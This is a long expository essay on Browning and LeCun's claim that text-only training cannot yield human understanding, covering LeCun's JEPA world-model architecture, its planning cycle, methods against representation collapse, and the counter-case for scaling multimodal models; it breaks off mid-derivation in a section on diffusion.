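# Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning on the limits of language and the need for world models

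## What Browning and LeCun argued about language

The philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that a machine that learns from text alone cannot reach a human understanding of the world. They made this case in *AI and the limits of language*, an August 2022 essay in the magazine Noema. LeCun has since built a research program and a company around a different way for machines to learn. Browning and LeCun's opponents expect larger models, trained on pictures and video as well as text, to reach that understanding without a new way of learning.

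Browning and LeCun wrote the essay in response to a dispute over LaMDA, a Google chatbot. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, found its conversation so impressive that he declared it a person. Some people scoffed, others thought the next such system might qualify, and others pointed out that humans are easy to fool, as when they see saints in toast. Browning and LeCun took these mixed reactions as a sign that nobody agreed on how to understand these systems, which passed one common-sense test after another but still produced nonsense and dangerous advice.

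Browning was then a postdoctoral researcher in New York University's computer science department, working on the philosophy of AI. LeCun was a professor there and chief AI scientist at Meta. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta after twelve years to build his alternative. His company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), so he now has a commercial as well as a scientific stake in the argument.

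A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next token of a text. A token is a unit of a model's input, such as a word fragment or, in models that take pictures, an encoded patch of an image. LeCun explained in a March 2024 interview (the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A multimodal model learns from images, sound or video as well as text. In one common design, a separate vision network turns each picture into a list of tokens, which the language model receives alongside the words.

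A world model, in LeCun's sense, is a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. It only needs to cover what matters for choosing the action. For example, someone about to push a glass across a table has to predict whether it will slide or tip over, but can ignore the reflections in it.

### The argument of the essay

Browning and LeCun reject the view that all knowledge is linguistic. On this view, to know something is to think the right sentence and grasp how it connects with other true ones. They find this view in much of the philosophy and science of the last two centuries, and behind early AI. Researchers in what is now called symbolic AI entered true sentences into a database by hand and linked them with rules of logic, and they considered a machine intelligent if it produced the right sentence at the right time. The Turing test, which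 judges a machine by its conversation, rests on the same idea. If the view were correct, a machine that had read everything would know nearly everything.

They reply that language is one of several formats for information. Every format compresses information, and formats differ in what they leave out. Language works well for describing discrete objects, their properties and their relations at a high level of abstraction, but poorly for irregular shapes, the workings of a complicated mechanism, or the movements that keep a surfer on a wave. Images, maps and recordings capture some of this, and practiced skill, which they liken to the knowledge in a trained neural network, captures more. Reading a musical score differs from hearing a recording of the piece, and both differ from being able to play it. Pictures have limits too, since nobody can draw "either Picasso or Twombly".

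Browning and LeCun also say that language is a low-bandwidth channel. A sentence on its own conveys little and is often ambiguous. In "the box was in the pen", the pen might be a writing instrument or a playpen. People understand each other because they share a nonlinguistic understanding of the situations they talk about, such as watching the same football game or ordering from a waiter. Browning and LeCun also point to research on schoolchildren in which reading comprehension depended chiefly on how much a child already knew about the topic, more than on general reading strategies.

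They conclude from this that a machine trained only on text can't come close to human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe". They argue that its understanding would stay shallow, like that of students who repeat their professors' jargon without knowing what it means.

Browning and LeCun still credit LLMs with real skills. A question usually has a few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a network that must predict the answer has to learn skills such as explaining a joke or solving a logic puzzle. They call this genuine understanding and see little use in withholding the word. But they argue that an LLM can explain a concept and still fail to use it. For example, it can say which words are offensive and then use them. They also cite failures in memory and long division, but these were failures of 2022 models, and the general argument does not depend on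 them.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The premises are hard to dispute, but they do not justify "never". Although text leaves out a great deal, a learner may still be able to infer the missing part from text. One sentence about a box and a pen does not reveal their sizes, but millions of sentences about what people put into boxes, pockets and playpens narrow the possibilities a lot. Browning and LeCun describe this process when they explain that LLMs recover the background of a sentence from the words around it. Isolated sentences leave out so much that a reader needs background knowledge, but this does not establish where the reader has to get it.

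Studies reviewed by Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* show that people born blind learn from language what animals look like, and that their knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions, with color the main exception. Xie and Alanwar treat a word as an index into a codebook that a community shares. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can work out which concepts resemble one another and how they combine. Text does not contain the perceptual content of each entry, so a model without sensors has to guess at it from neighboring entries. If this is right, Browning and LeCun have correctly identified what is missing but underrated how much of it a learner can reconstruct. The parallel with blindness is imperfect, because a blind person brings touch, hearing and a lifetime of handling things to a description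 of an elephant, and a model trained only on text has no such experience.

Theorists disagree about whether a system can learn meaning from text alone. In Xie and Alanwar's survey, Bender and Koller side with Browning and LeCun, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Merrill and colleagues formalized this claim. They showed that a learner can emulate meaning from the assertions in a text if the language is transparent enough, but that emulation can become uncomputable once the same expression can take different values in different contexts. Ordinary language is full of such expressions, including "pen". However, the proof covers only exact emulation, so how good an approximation might be remains largely open. By contrast, Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, which a text-trained model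 could largely capture. Søgaard argues that a model could probably learn even what words refer to, because patterns of word co-occurrence are stable across languages and media.

Part of the essay's conclusion is true almost by definition, because a system with no sensors or muscles cannot surf, however much it reads about surfing. But that doesn't settle whether such a system could know that an unsupported cup falls, or plan how to get a sofa through a door. LeCun has sometimes been more cautious than he was in the essay. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he answered "most probably no" to the question of whether a machine could build a world model by predicting words.

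A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the original example, a city council refuses some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. The researchers who turned such pairs into the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 held that only a machine capable of full-bodied thinking would pass. By 2021 they conceded that LLMs had soundly beaten it. In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) accept the result but deny that it shows common sense. They argue that resolving pronouns looked like a test of common sense only under the assumptions about language and knowledge that went with symbolic AI. Without those assumptions, they argue, the challenge tests competence in language, as does every other test conducted in words.

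This explains how a machine could pass a test of common sense without having any, which the Noema essay had left rather open. It also makes the position harder to refute. If no success in words can count as evidence that an LLM understands, then failures in words should not count as evidence against it either, including several that Browning and LeCun had cited in 2022. The evidence has to come from outside language, and LeCun's own examples have moved in that direction. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed mathematics among the things LLMs are not good for. Two years later, in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) took for granted that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why it still cannot clear a dinner table.

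### Counting bytes

LeCun has quantified the bandwidth premise by comparing the amount of text used to train an LLM with the amount of visual data a four-year-old has taken in. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and has about two million optic nerve fibers. Multiplying the seconds by the number of fibers and the bytes per second each carries gives the child's total in bytes. LeCun has published two sets of figures for this comparison.

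| | LeCun, March 2024 | LeCun, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Time for a person to read it | 170,000 years | 400,000 years |
| Bytes per second per fiber | 10 | 1 |
| Total vision by age four | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes | about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Vision divided by text | over 50 | about 1.3 |

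The gap between how much data a four-year-old has seen and how much an LLM is trained on has nearly closed, because training sets grew and LeCun cut his estimate of the data rate per nerve fiber tenfold. The lower rate fits the physiology better. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of roughly 10⁷ bits per second for one human retina with a million output cells, or a little over one byte per second per fiber. On the 2026 figures, the child has still seen more data than the LLM, but a training set about 30 percent larger would eliminate the difference.

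Raw bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use. One moment of vision looks much like the next, and the two eyes send nearly the same picture. Text is repetitive too, but its writers have already left out most of what they saw. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so it may hold far more per byte than vision does, perhaps enough to build a model of the physical world. LeCun answered that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, and that the environment is much richer than anything language can express. He added that people who build something or grab an object plan by imagining the outcome, without words. This may well be true, but it is a claim about what vision contains, which the byte count does not support.

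A better answer follows from what LeCun told James Manyika of Google in their published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He hoped that a system trained to predict video would discover the structure behind it, for example that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Prediction works only where one part of the input depends on another, and this same dependence makes the input redundant. A learner needs the similarity between successive views to find out that a chair stays put when one walks around it. Yet LeCun also wants the learner to discard every detail it cannot predict, and those details take up bytes too, so his own theory gives no reason to count every byte.

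A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* said the comparison should include blind and deafblind people and count the images that today's models train on. This seems to me the harder problem for the comparison.

According to figures that Xie and Alanwar collect, touch carries about a million bits per second and hearing a tenth of that. At those rates, a blind child would take in roughly 8 × 10¹² bytes over 16,000 waking hours, less than a tenth of the text in LeCun's 2026 figures. The estimate for touch dates from the 1980s, but even if it is ten times too low, the child would still receive less data than the LLM. Blind children nevertheless come to understand the physical world, so a shortage of data cannot be what holds an LLM back. If Browning and LeCun are right, the reason must be the kind of data or how the learner uses it.

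### Data, method or a body

Two weeks after the essay appeared, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommended it on Twitter, in a post saved on the link collection upcarta. He asked how much an AI can learn from internet text alone, whether a lot of images and video would help, and whether researchers need to build embodied agents. He thus distinguished training an AI on richer data from giving it a body. The training method is a separate question, since two researchers can agree to use video and still disagree about what the network should predict.

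In their Noema essay, Browning and LeCun call for richer data. They write that the underlying problem is language, not the AI, and say that neural networks excel at exactly the fine, context-bound patterns that words fail to convey. Nothing in their argument counts against a network that learns by predicting video. They are less definite about whether a machine needs a body. They remark that an LLM has no stable body and contrast it with humans, who explore the world and experiment in it. But none of their premises requires a machine to have a body, and "watching the spectacle of the world" comes first in their list of the ways humans acquire deep understanding.

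Outside the essay, LeCun also specifies how models should learn. He thinks predicting every detail of a video fails where predicting the next word succeeds, and his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation of the missing input. His objection to predicting every detail applies to multimodal models, which the argument about language does not cover. He is much less demanding about embodiment. He told Fridman that the grounding he considers necessary could come from a simulation. In the abstract of the 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a video model built on his design, the goal is to learn to understand the world and to act "largely by observation". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the passage, which describes a mix of internet video and a small amount of robot data.

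A world model needs some data about actions, because LeCun defines it by its ability to predict their effects. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun distinguishes models that predict how events unfold by themselves from models that predict the effect of an intervention. Astronomers can't move the planets, but predicting the planets' paths became far simpler once people realized that they all circle the Sun. Infants do intervene. At about eight months, LeCun says, they throw toy after toy from a highchair and watch each one fall.

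Supporters of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having and using a body, draw a stronger conclusion from cases like the infant's: no amount of video can replace acting. They argue that a spectator sees only that two events go together, while someone who can intervene learns which one causes the other, and learns it in terms of their own movements. LeCun's example of astronomers shows that observation can sometimes be enough, although the astronomers had spent years pushing and dropping things before they studied the sky.

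*Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data*, a 2025 opinion paper, offers some evidence that more video is not enough to teach a model intuitive physics, the everyday expectations that objects persist when hidden and fall when unsupported. The researchers trained a V-JEPA model on footage that captures part of a child's visual experience from the child's own viewpoint. It performed comparably to the leading models with 0.01 percent of their data, and the leading models still fall short of people on tests of intuitive physics. The experiment cannot show whether having a body would help, because the model only watches video.

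## LeCun's design for a machine that learns how the world works

Two months before the Noema essay appeared, LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed a machine that learns a world model and plans with it. LeCun said that other researchers had already formulated almost all of the paper's ideas, and he aimed to assemble them into one system. The paper also explains why he thinks larger versions of current models will not reach human-level AI.

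### Two objections to scaling

LeCun's first objection is that current models turn every input into tokens and are generative, meaning they learn to produce the input in full detail. This suits text because a model can give each token in a finite vocabulary its own probability, but video has no such vocabulary. Even a black-and-white frame of 100 by 100 pixels has more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and LeCun argues that no model can represent a probability distribution over that many possibilities. He adds that most of the detail, such as the texture of a carpet or the ripples on a pond, is not worth predicting.

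LeCun was still making this case in 2026, though a little more mildly. In his conversation with Manyika, he describes the approach he opposes as "let's just tokenize the world", which means cutting each video frame into squares, encoding each square as if it were a word, and training a gigantic model to predict the next frames. He says this "doesn't work that well", whereas in 2022 he had written that this kind of prediction doesn't work for video.

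The milder version is easier to defend. The number of possible pages of text is also astronomical, and an LLM handles this by predicting one token at a time, which implicitly gives every page a probability. A model can treat a video frame the same way if an encoder first turns each patch into one of a finite set of codes. But the model may still waste its capacity on predicting every leaf and ripple and learn little about the objects in the scene. Only experiments can settle whether this happens, and today's video generators are the obvious test.

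The second objection is about reasoning. LeCun wrote in 2022 that current models cannot explore several interpretations of a scene or search for the best course of action, and that giving them a new goal on the fly was "essentially impossible". He blamed the lack of abstract latent variables, quantities that a model has to infer because it cannot observe them. Later systems have weakened this as a general claim. In the conversation with Manyika, he grants that some systems built on LLMs do search, by generating many candidate answers and having a second network pick the best. He calls this a very primitive form of search and says that search should take place in a continuous representation space instead of among tokens. But he also accepts that AI now wins the International Mathematical Olympiad, so primitive search evidently works well where a machine can check the answer, as it can with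 a proof. The objection is stronger for physical action, because a robot can check a plan for moving a cup only by carrying it out or predicting what would happen.

LeCun also told Manyika that developers fine-tune LLMs on answers written by experts, but that there will always be rare questions the experts did not cover, and a system that seemed smart suddenly looks stupid when asked one. This weakness is hardly specific to LLMs, since LeCun wrote in the 2022 paper that a world model's quality would also depend greatly on the diversity of the situations it observes in training.

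### One planning cycle

LeCun's proposed machine has six modules: configurator, perception, world model, cost, actor and short-term memory. Their roles are easiest to follow in a single task, such as a robot putting a cup on a shelf.

1. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task, for example so that perception extracts the position of the cup and ignores the wallpaper.
2. Perception encodes the camera image as a representation of the current state, s[0].
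3. The actor generates a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
4. The world model predicts the outcome of each action in turn: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
5. The cost module gives every predicted state a number, called its energy, which is lower for better states. The total for the plan is the sum.
6. The actor changes the actions so as to lower the total, and steps 4 to 6 repeat until the plan stops improving.
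7. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, looks again and starts over.

The energy is the sum of the cost module's two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Engineers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, which covers problems such as excessive force on the arm or a low battery. LeCun doesn't want learning to alter it, because the machine's behavior could then drift. The critic is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost, so the machine doesn't have to simulate the distant future. It learns from the short-term memory, which stores past states and the costs that followed them.

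Step 6 depends on all the modules being differentiable, which lets a computer calculate how a small change in each action would affect the total cost and adjust all the actions at once. A robot without a world model can't do this calculation and has to try out variations physically, which is slow and can be dangerous. Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the machine learns the model, and part of the cost, from data. Because this planning is laborious, he also wants the machine to train a separate network to reproduce the actions that planning found, so that a practiced skill no longer needs planning.

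In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) ran a reduced version of the cycle on a real robot arm, without an intrinsic cost, critic or configurator. The energy is the distance between the representation that the model predicts for the end of the plan and the one that the encoder computes from a picture of the goal. The planner draws many random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest energy, draws new ones close to them and repeats this several times.

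### Predicting a representation

JEPA is LeCun's design for the world model. Call what the machine has observed x and what it has yet to observe y. If x is a clip of a car approaching a fork in the road, y is the clip of the next few seconds. One encoder turns x into a representation s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor then guesses s_y from s_x with the help of a latent variable z, which stands for whatever x leaves undetermined. The energy of the pair is the distance D between the guess and the target, for the value of z that makes it smallest:

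F(x, y) = min over z of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

Low energy means that y is a plausible continuation of x. This is a weaker requirement than predicting y, because many continuations can have low energy.

LeCun uses the fork to show why z matters. As a numerical example, suppose s_y is −1 if the car takes the left branch and +1 if it takes the right, each half the time, and D is the squared distance. A predictor without z must output a single guess p. Its average error is ½(p + 1)² + ½(p − 1)², or p² + 1, which is smallest at p = 0, so the best single guess puts the car on the grass between the two branches. If z can take two values, the predictor can output −1 for one and +1 for the other.

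| Where the car ends up | Energy with a single guess of 0 | Energy with a two-valued z | Energy if z can be any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (left branch) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (grass between the branches) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 (right branch) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +3 (a field) | 9 | 4 | 0 |

In the last column, z carries too much information. The predictor can ignore s_x and copy z to its output, so every outcome fits perfectly and the energy can no longer be used to tell a road from a field. LeCun therefore wants z to carry as little information as possible.

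The fork is an argument for latent variables but not for JEPA in particular, because a generative model with a latent variable could also cover both branches. So could a token predictor that gives each branch a probability of one half. The argument for JEPA is that it can leave out irrelevant detail in the rest of the scene. A generative model also has to account for the trees along the road and the texture of the sidewalk, while a JEPA's encoder can give the same s_y to every arrangement of the leaves, so the predictor doesn't have to account for them.

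Yet the best-known models built on the design have no z of this kind. V-JEPA 2 makes one guess for each missing piece of video, and so does LeWorldModel, a small model trained from raw pixels for simulated control tasks (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026, *LeWorldModel*). LeWorldModel uses squared distance, which would pull its guess toward the grass. V-JEPA 2 uses absolute distance, under which every guess from −1 to +1 has the same average error. An encoder could avoid the problem by leaving the turn out of s_y, but a driver behind the car needs to know about it. A single guess works better when the machine is driving, because its own action settles which way the car goes. LeCun sees no conceptual difference between an action and a latent variable, but an agent can choose only its own actions. Planning around other drivers means sampling values of z, and ten forks in a row give 1,024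 possible futures.

### Preventing collapse

A JEPA can reach zero error without learning anything. If both encoders give every input the same representation, the predictor only has to output that constant. This failure, which researchers call collapse, is possible because the encoders are allowed to discard details. A model that reconstructs its input can't collapse like this, because a constant doesn't contain enough information to rebuild a picture.

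One remedy is to use contrastive methods, which train the network on both real and false pairs of x and y so that it gives the false pairs high energy. A false pair might be a clip and the continuation of a different clip. LeCun rejects these methods because they raise the energy only where there are false examples, and in the worst case the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers methods that regulate the representations as a group. One of these, VICReg, which he helped develop, makes each number in the representation vary across a batch of inputs and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information.

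Assran and colleagues prevented collapse differently in V-JEPA 2. They hide patches of a video and train the network to minimize

‖P_φ(Δ_y, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y))‖₁

Here x is the video with patches missing, y is the video that supplies the targets, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ_y marks where the missing patches were. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over the missing patches only. The second encoder has weights θ̄, a moving average of the first encoder's recent weights θ, so it changes slowly. The stop-gradient, sg, keeps training from reducing the error by adjusting the target directly, such as by pushing it toward a constant.

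This works in practice, but a constant encoder would still get the best possible score on the formula, zero, so something about training must steer the network away from that solution. Maes and colleagues note that the method does not in general minimize any well-defined objective and that theorists understand it poorly. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the search for safeguards against collapse to Whac-A-Mole.

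Their own remedy is to specify the shape that the representations should form as a group. LeJEPA pushes them toward an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. This discourages collapse, because a collapsed encoder produces a single point, which has no spread. Balestriero and LeCun also proved that, for a given total spread, this shape is best for a broad range of tasks that the designer does not know in advance. If the cloud were long in one direction and thin in another, tasks that depend on the thin direction would be harder to learn from limited data.

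Testing whether a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is Gaussian is difficult, so LeWorldModel projects the cloud onto 1,024 random lines and tests the distribution along each. By a classical theorem, the whole cloud is Gaussian if its projection onto every possible line is. The model's loss has two terms, the squared error in predicting the next representation and this Gaussian penalty, and only the weight between them needs tuning. According to Maes and colleagues, the only earlier method that trained a comparable model from pixels in one go had six settings to tune.

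### When the representation matches the world

A representation that avoids collapse can still be poor. For example, it might mix a cup's position together with its color and the lighting. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives conditions under which this cannot happen.

They suppose that the true state of the world is a list of numbers, w, which the machine never sees. It sees only images, which some unknown and possibly very complicated process generates from w. The numbers are independent of one another, each follows a Gaussian distribution, and the state changes from one view to the next according to

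w′ = ρw + √(1 − ρ²) η

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state persists and η is fresh Gaussian noise. Klindt and colleagues proved that if the encoder satisfies the Gaussian condition and makes successive representations as similar as possible, its output must equal w up to a rotation or reflection.

This is because distortion makes a representation less predictable. A linear feature of w has a correlation of ρ between one view and the next, a quadratic component only ρ², and a cubic one ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, the quadratic and cubic correlations are 0.81 and 0.73. Since training maximizes the correlation, it removes every component that distorts the true state. Rotations preserve distances, so the best plan in the learned representation is also the best in the world, provided the planning objective doesn't depend on how the state is rotated.

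They also proved a converse. Among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by adding noise, the guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. This severe restriction excludes the car at the fork, because a variable that is either −1 or +1 is not Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that many quantities that matter for a task are sums of smaller ones, and such sums tend to be Gaussian, but they call this an argument and not evidence.

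Klindt and colleagues ran an experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, the encoder recovered them from images with an R² of up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the images came from recordings of the arm pursuing goals, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. But a robot doing useful work produces data much more like the recordings than the Gaussian samples. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting training data by something closer to a random walk.

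The theorem also assumes that the Gaussian penalty makes the representations follow an isotropic Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that in practice it does not. They argue that LeJEPA's two aims conflict because making successive views similar ties the length of a representation to its direction, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. They replaced the penalty with one that controls length and direction separately, and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image collection in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. This undermines the claim that the Gaussian is the right target for real images, but it doesn't refute the theorem, since Klindt and colleagues also proved that small departures from its conditions cause only small errors.

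Even where the theorem holds, it leaves the rotation undetermined. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that must slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife. After a rotation, one learned number might be the sum of the two positions and another the difference, so changing either one moves both objects. No statistic of the representations can reveal this, because they form a round cloud, which has the same shape after any rotation. Zheng and colleagues instead look at which parts of the observation each learned number affects, and choose the rotation that leaves the fewest such dependencies. They proved that this recovers the individual variables, apart from their order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same parts and the effects do not cancel out. The rotation matters less for a planner than the example suggests, because it doesn't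 change the distance between whole states, so a goal picture with the cup moved and the knife in place still works. It becomes a problem when someone wants to set, monitor or penalize one variable by itself.

### What the 2022 paper left open

LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal. It is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals and set up the machine for each, but he left open how it could learn to do this. He was also unsure how best to limit the information in z, and whether searching for good actions would be too hard in practice. The first open question he listed was whether anyone could build a hierarchical JEPA and train it from video.

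The hierarchy in LeCun's design is meant to make long plans possible. Upper levels predict further ahead in less detail, and each level's plan provides subgoals for the level below. Similarly, a commuter first decides to drive to the station and catch a train, then works out how to leave the house, and settles the details of each step on the way, without planning every muscle movement in advance.

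In *H-JEPA* (October 2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, trained such a hierarchy as a single system. Each level has its own representation, and each step at one level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level plans toward a picture of the final goal, and the states it predicts along the way become the subgoals. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18 to 73 percent and reduced the computation used for planning. Part of the gain came from the separate representations, since a hierarchy with one shared representation did only about half as well. The upper levels kept the robot's position and lost the pose of its legs, much as LeCun had predicted.

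The results were weaker in the two simulated tasks that involved handling objects, where fast and slow changes are less distinct and the upper levels discarded little. In the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, adding a third level made performance much worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it well. The hierarchy also improved plans for real robot arms, but Zhang and colleagues evaluated those plans offline, on recorded video.

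So a hierarchical JEPA can be trained, at least on recordings that include the actions. Whether one can learn from ordinary video that objects persist and fall, as LeCun hoped, is still an open question. H-JEPA does take over one of the configurator's jobs by generating its own subgoals. With V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues had to give the robot pictures of the intermediate stages of picking up and placing an object, and the system moved on to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. People still supply H-JEPA's final goal and choose the number of levels and their time scales, and no part of it decides which costs matter for a new task.

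Planning also takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a standard H-JEPA starts from 25 to 800 candidate action sequences at each level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* replaces the refinement with a network that proposes candidates in one pass, and the planner picks the best one. This is close to LeCun's idea of turning slow planning into a practiced skill.

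Since leaving Meta, LeCun has pursued the design as executive chairman of AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. H-JEPA lists the company as an affiliation for all five of its authors, including Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta.

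## The case that larger multimodal models close the gap

LeCun's opponents hold that a network learns how the world works by predicting data about it, and that larger networks with more varied data will learn more. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) identify the bluntest version as a slogan from that year, "Scale is all you need", which some of its supporters applied to multimodal models. They also cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Browning and LeCun could have agreed too, since they credit LLMs with some genuine understanding, but they deny that it can become humanlike.

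### How much of the world is in text

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wrote in 2021 that systems like LaMDA "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts", as Mitchell and Krakauer quote him. He also co-wrote Noema's *The Model Is The Message*, which argues that "reality has outpaced the available language" for describing such systems.

In a 2022 essay, the Stanford linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning argued that text might be enough for some understanding. In his account, a word's meaning comes from its connections to objects or other words, and it comes in degrees. Someone who has played a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, knows more about the word than someone who has only read that it resembles an oboe, but the reader still knows something. On this view, a model trained on text has part of the meaning of most words, though how large that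 part can get is an open question.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality" that produced it. Text records what people did and thought, so a network can predict it better by modeling the people and their surroundings. For example, it will continue a story about a glass dropped on tiles more accurately if it has learned that glasses fall and break. Sutskever thought developers could still make a lot of progress with text alone, and he called multimodal training a very fruitful direction.

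This argument depends on what it means to predict "well". Perfect prediction might require a model of the world, but a system can predict fairly well using shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer describe an early language model, BERT, that nearly matched people at picking the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" pointed to many of the correct answers, and when they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

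LeCun said in Fridman's *Yann LeCun* interview of early 2022 that it was quite possible that intelligence is "just statistics of a particular kind", and he called filling in missing parts of the input "our best shot" at building it. He and Sutskever disagree about which data to use and what the network should predict.

The best-known experiment on whether a sequence predictor models the process that produces the sequence uses the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to identify the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe's error rate was as low as 1.7 percent. When they altered the activity to encode a different board, the predicted moves changed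 to match that board, so the network was using this information and not just storing it.

An essay in The Gradient doubts that the result carries over to language. A list of Othello moves determines the whole board, but a description of a kitchen leaves out most of the kitchen. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* also reports contrary evidence from Othello itself. Researchers found that such models predict the allowable moves accurately but infer the overall arrangement of the pieces poorly. In a simpler test, where something moves along a row of positions, the models' assumptions matched the real structure with two or three positions but diverged from it as the number grew.

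The two Othello findings are compatible. A probe can find information that the network doesn't rely on when it learns something new. Different board positions can also allow the same moves, and training a network only to predict moves does little to make it distinguish those positions. This limits Sutskever's argument, because prediction teaches a network the distinctions that affect the next token, which may be fewer than a person would draw.

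In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, a 2025 study from Meta and Oxford, Han and colleagues trained language models on different mixtures of text, then connected each to a vision network and tested it on questions about pictures. The ability to reason about pictures came mostly from text such as code, mathematics and academic writing, and kept improving with more of it. Descriptions of how things look also helped, but the benefit soon leveled off. The ability to recognize what is in a picture depended more on the vision network and the later training on images. This suggests that text supplies much of what a model needs to reason about a scene, but less of what it needs to recognize what is there. Answering questions about pictures doesn't establish whether the models could predict what would happen next in a scene.

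### Models trained on more than text

The Noema essay's conclusion is about systems trained "on language alone", and the leading models no longer fit that description. Google trains its Gemini models on images, sound and video as well as text. So the essay could be right about text-only systems and still have no bearing on whether Gemini reaches human understanding.

LeCun didn't expect multimodal training to change much. When Fridman asked him about it in 2022, he said it was interesting in the short term but didn't address the important problem, which for him was learning predictive models of the world. He still didn't separate the two issues at Davos in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quotes him as ruling out human-level intelligence from "training LLMs or by training on text only". His rivals' models are no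 longer trained on text only. They count as LLMs only if the term includes models that learn from video, and in that case his argument depends on his objection to predicting tokens or pixels.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and oversees Gemini, is the most prominent defender of learning from video by generating it. He thinks scale alone may not be enough. Kahn reports that he thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary, and that he listed the gaps as learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. These overlap with LeCun's list of what is missing, but Hassabis expects to add the missing pieces to models like today's, while LeCun wants to replace the way those models learn.

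Sutskever has become more doubtful as well. Even in 2023 he told Patel that human-level AI would quite likely not take exactly the same form as the models of the time. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he called LLMs' ability to generalize "inadequate" and wondered whether reinforcement learning or poor data selection was the cause. This supports LeCun's complaint that the models fail on unfamiliar problems, but not his explanation of why they fail.

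### Video generators

When LeCun spoke to Fridman in 2022 about representing the many plausible continuations of a video clip, he said "we just have no idea how to do this properly". Video generators have since avoided the problem by producing one plausible continuation at a time, and a different one if run again.

Many of them use diffusion, which LeCun explains in his conversation with Manyika. Developers add noise to real data and train a network to remove a little of it. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Networks of this kind often train on squared error, the same measure that placed the car on the grass between the two roads at the fork, but they avoid that mistake.

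Let the car's true position y be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let the network see x = y + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. The guess that minimizes the average squared error is

E[y | x] = tanh(x / σ²)

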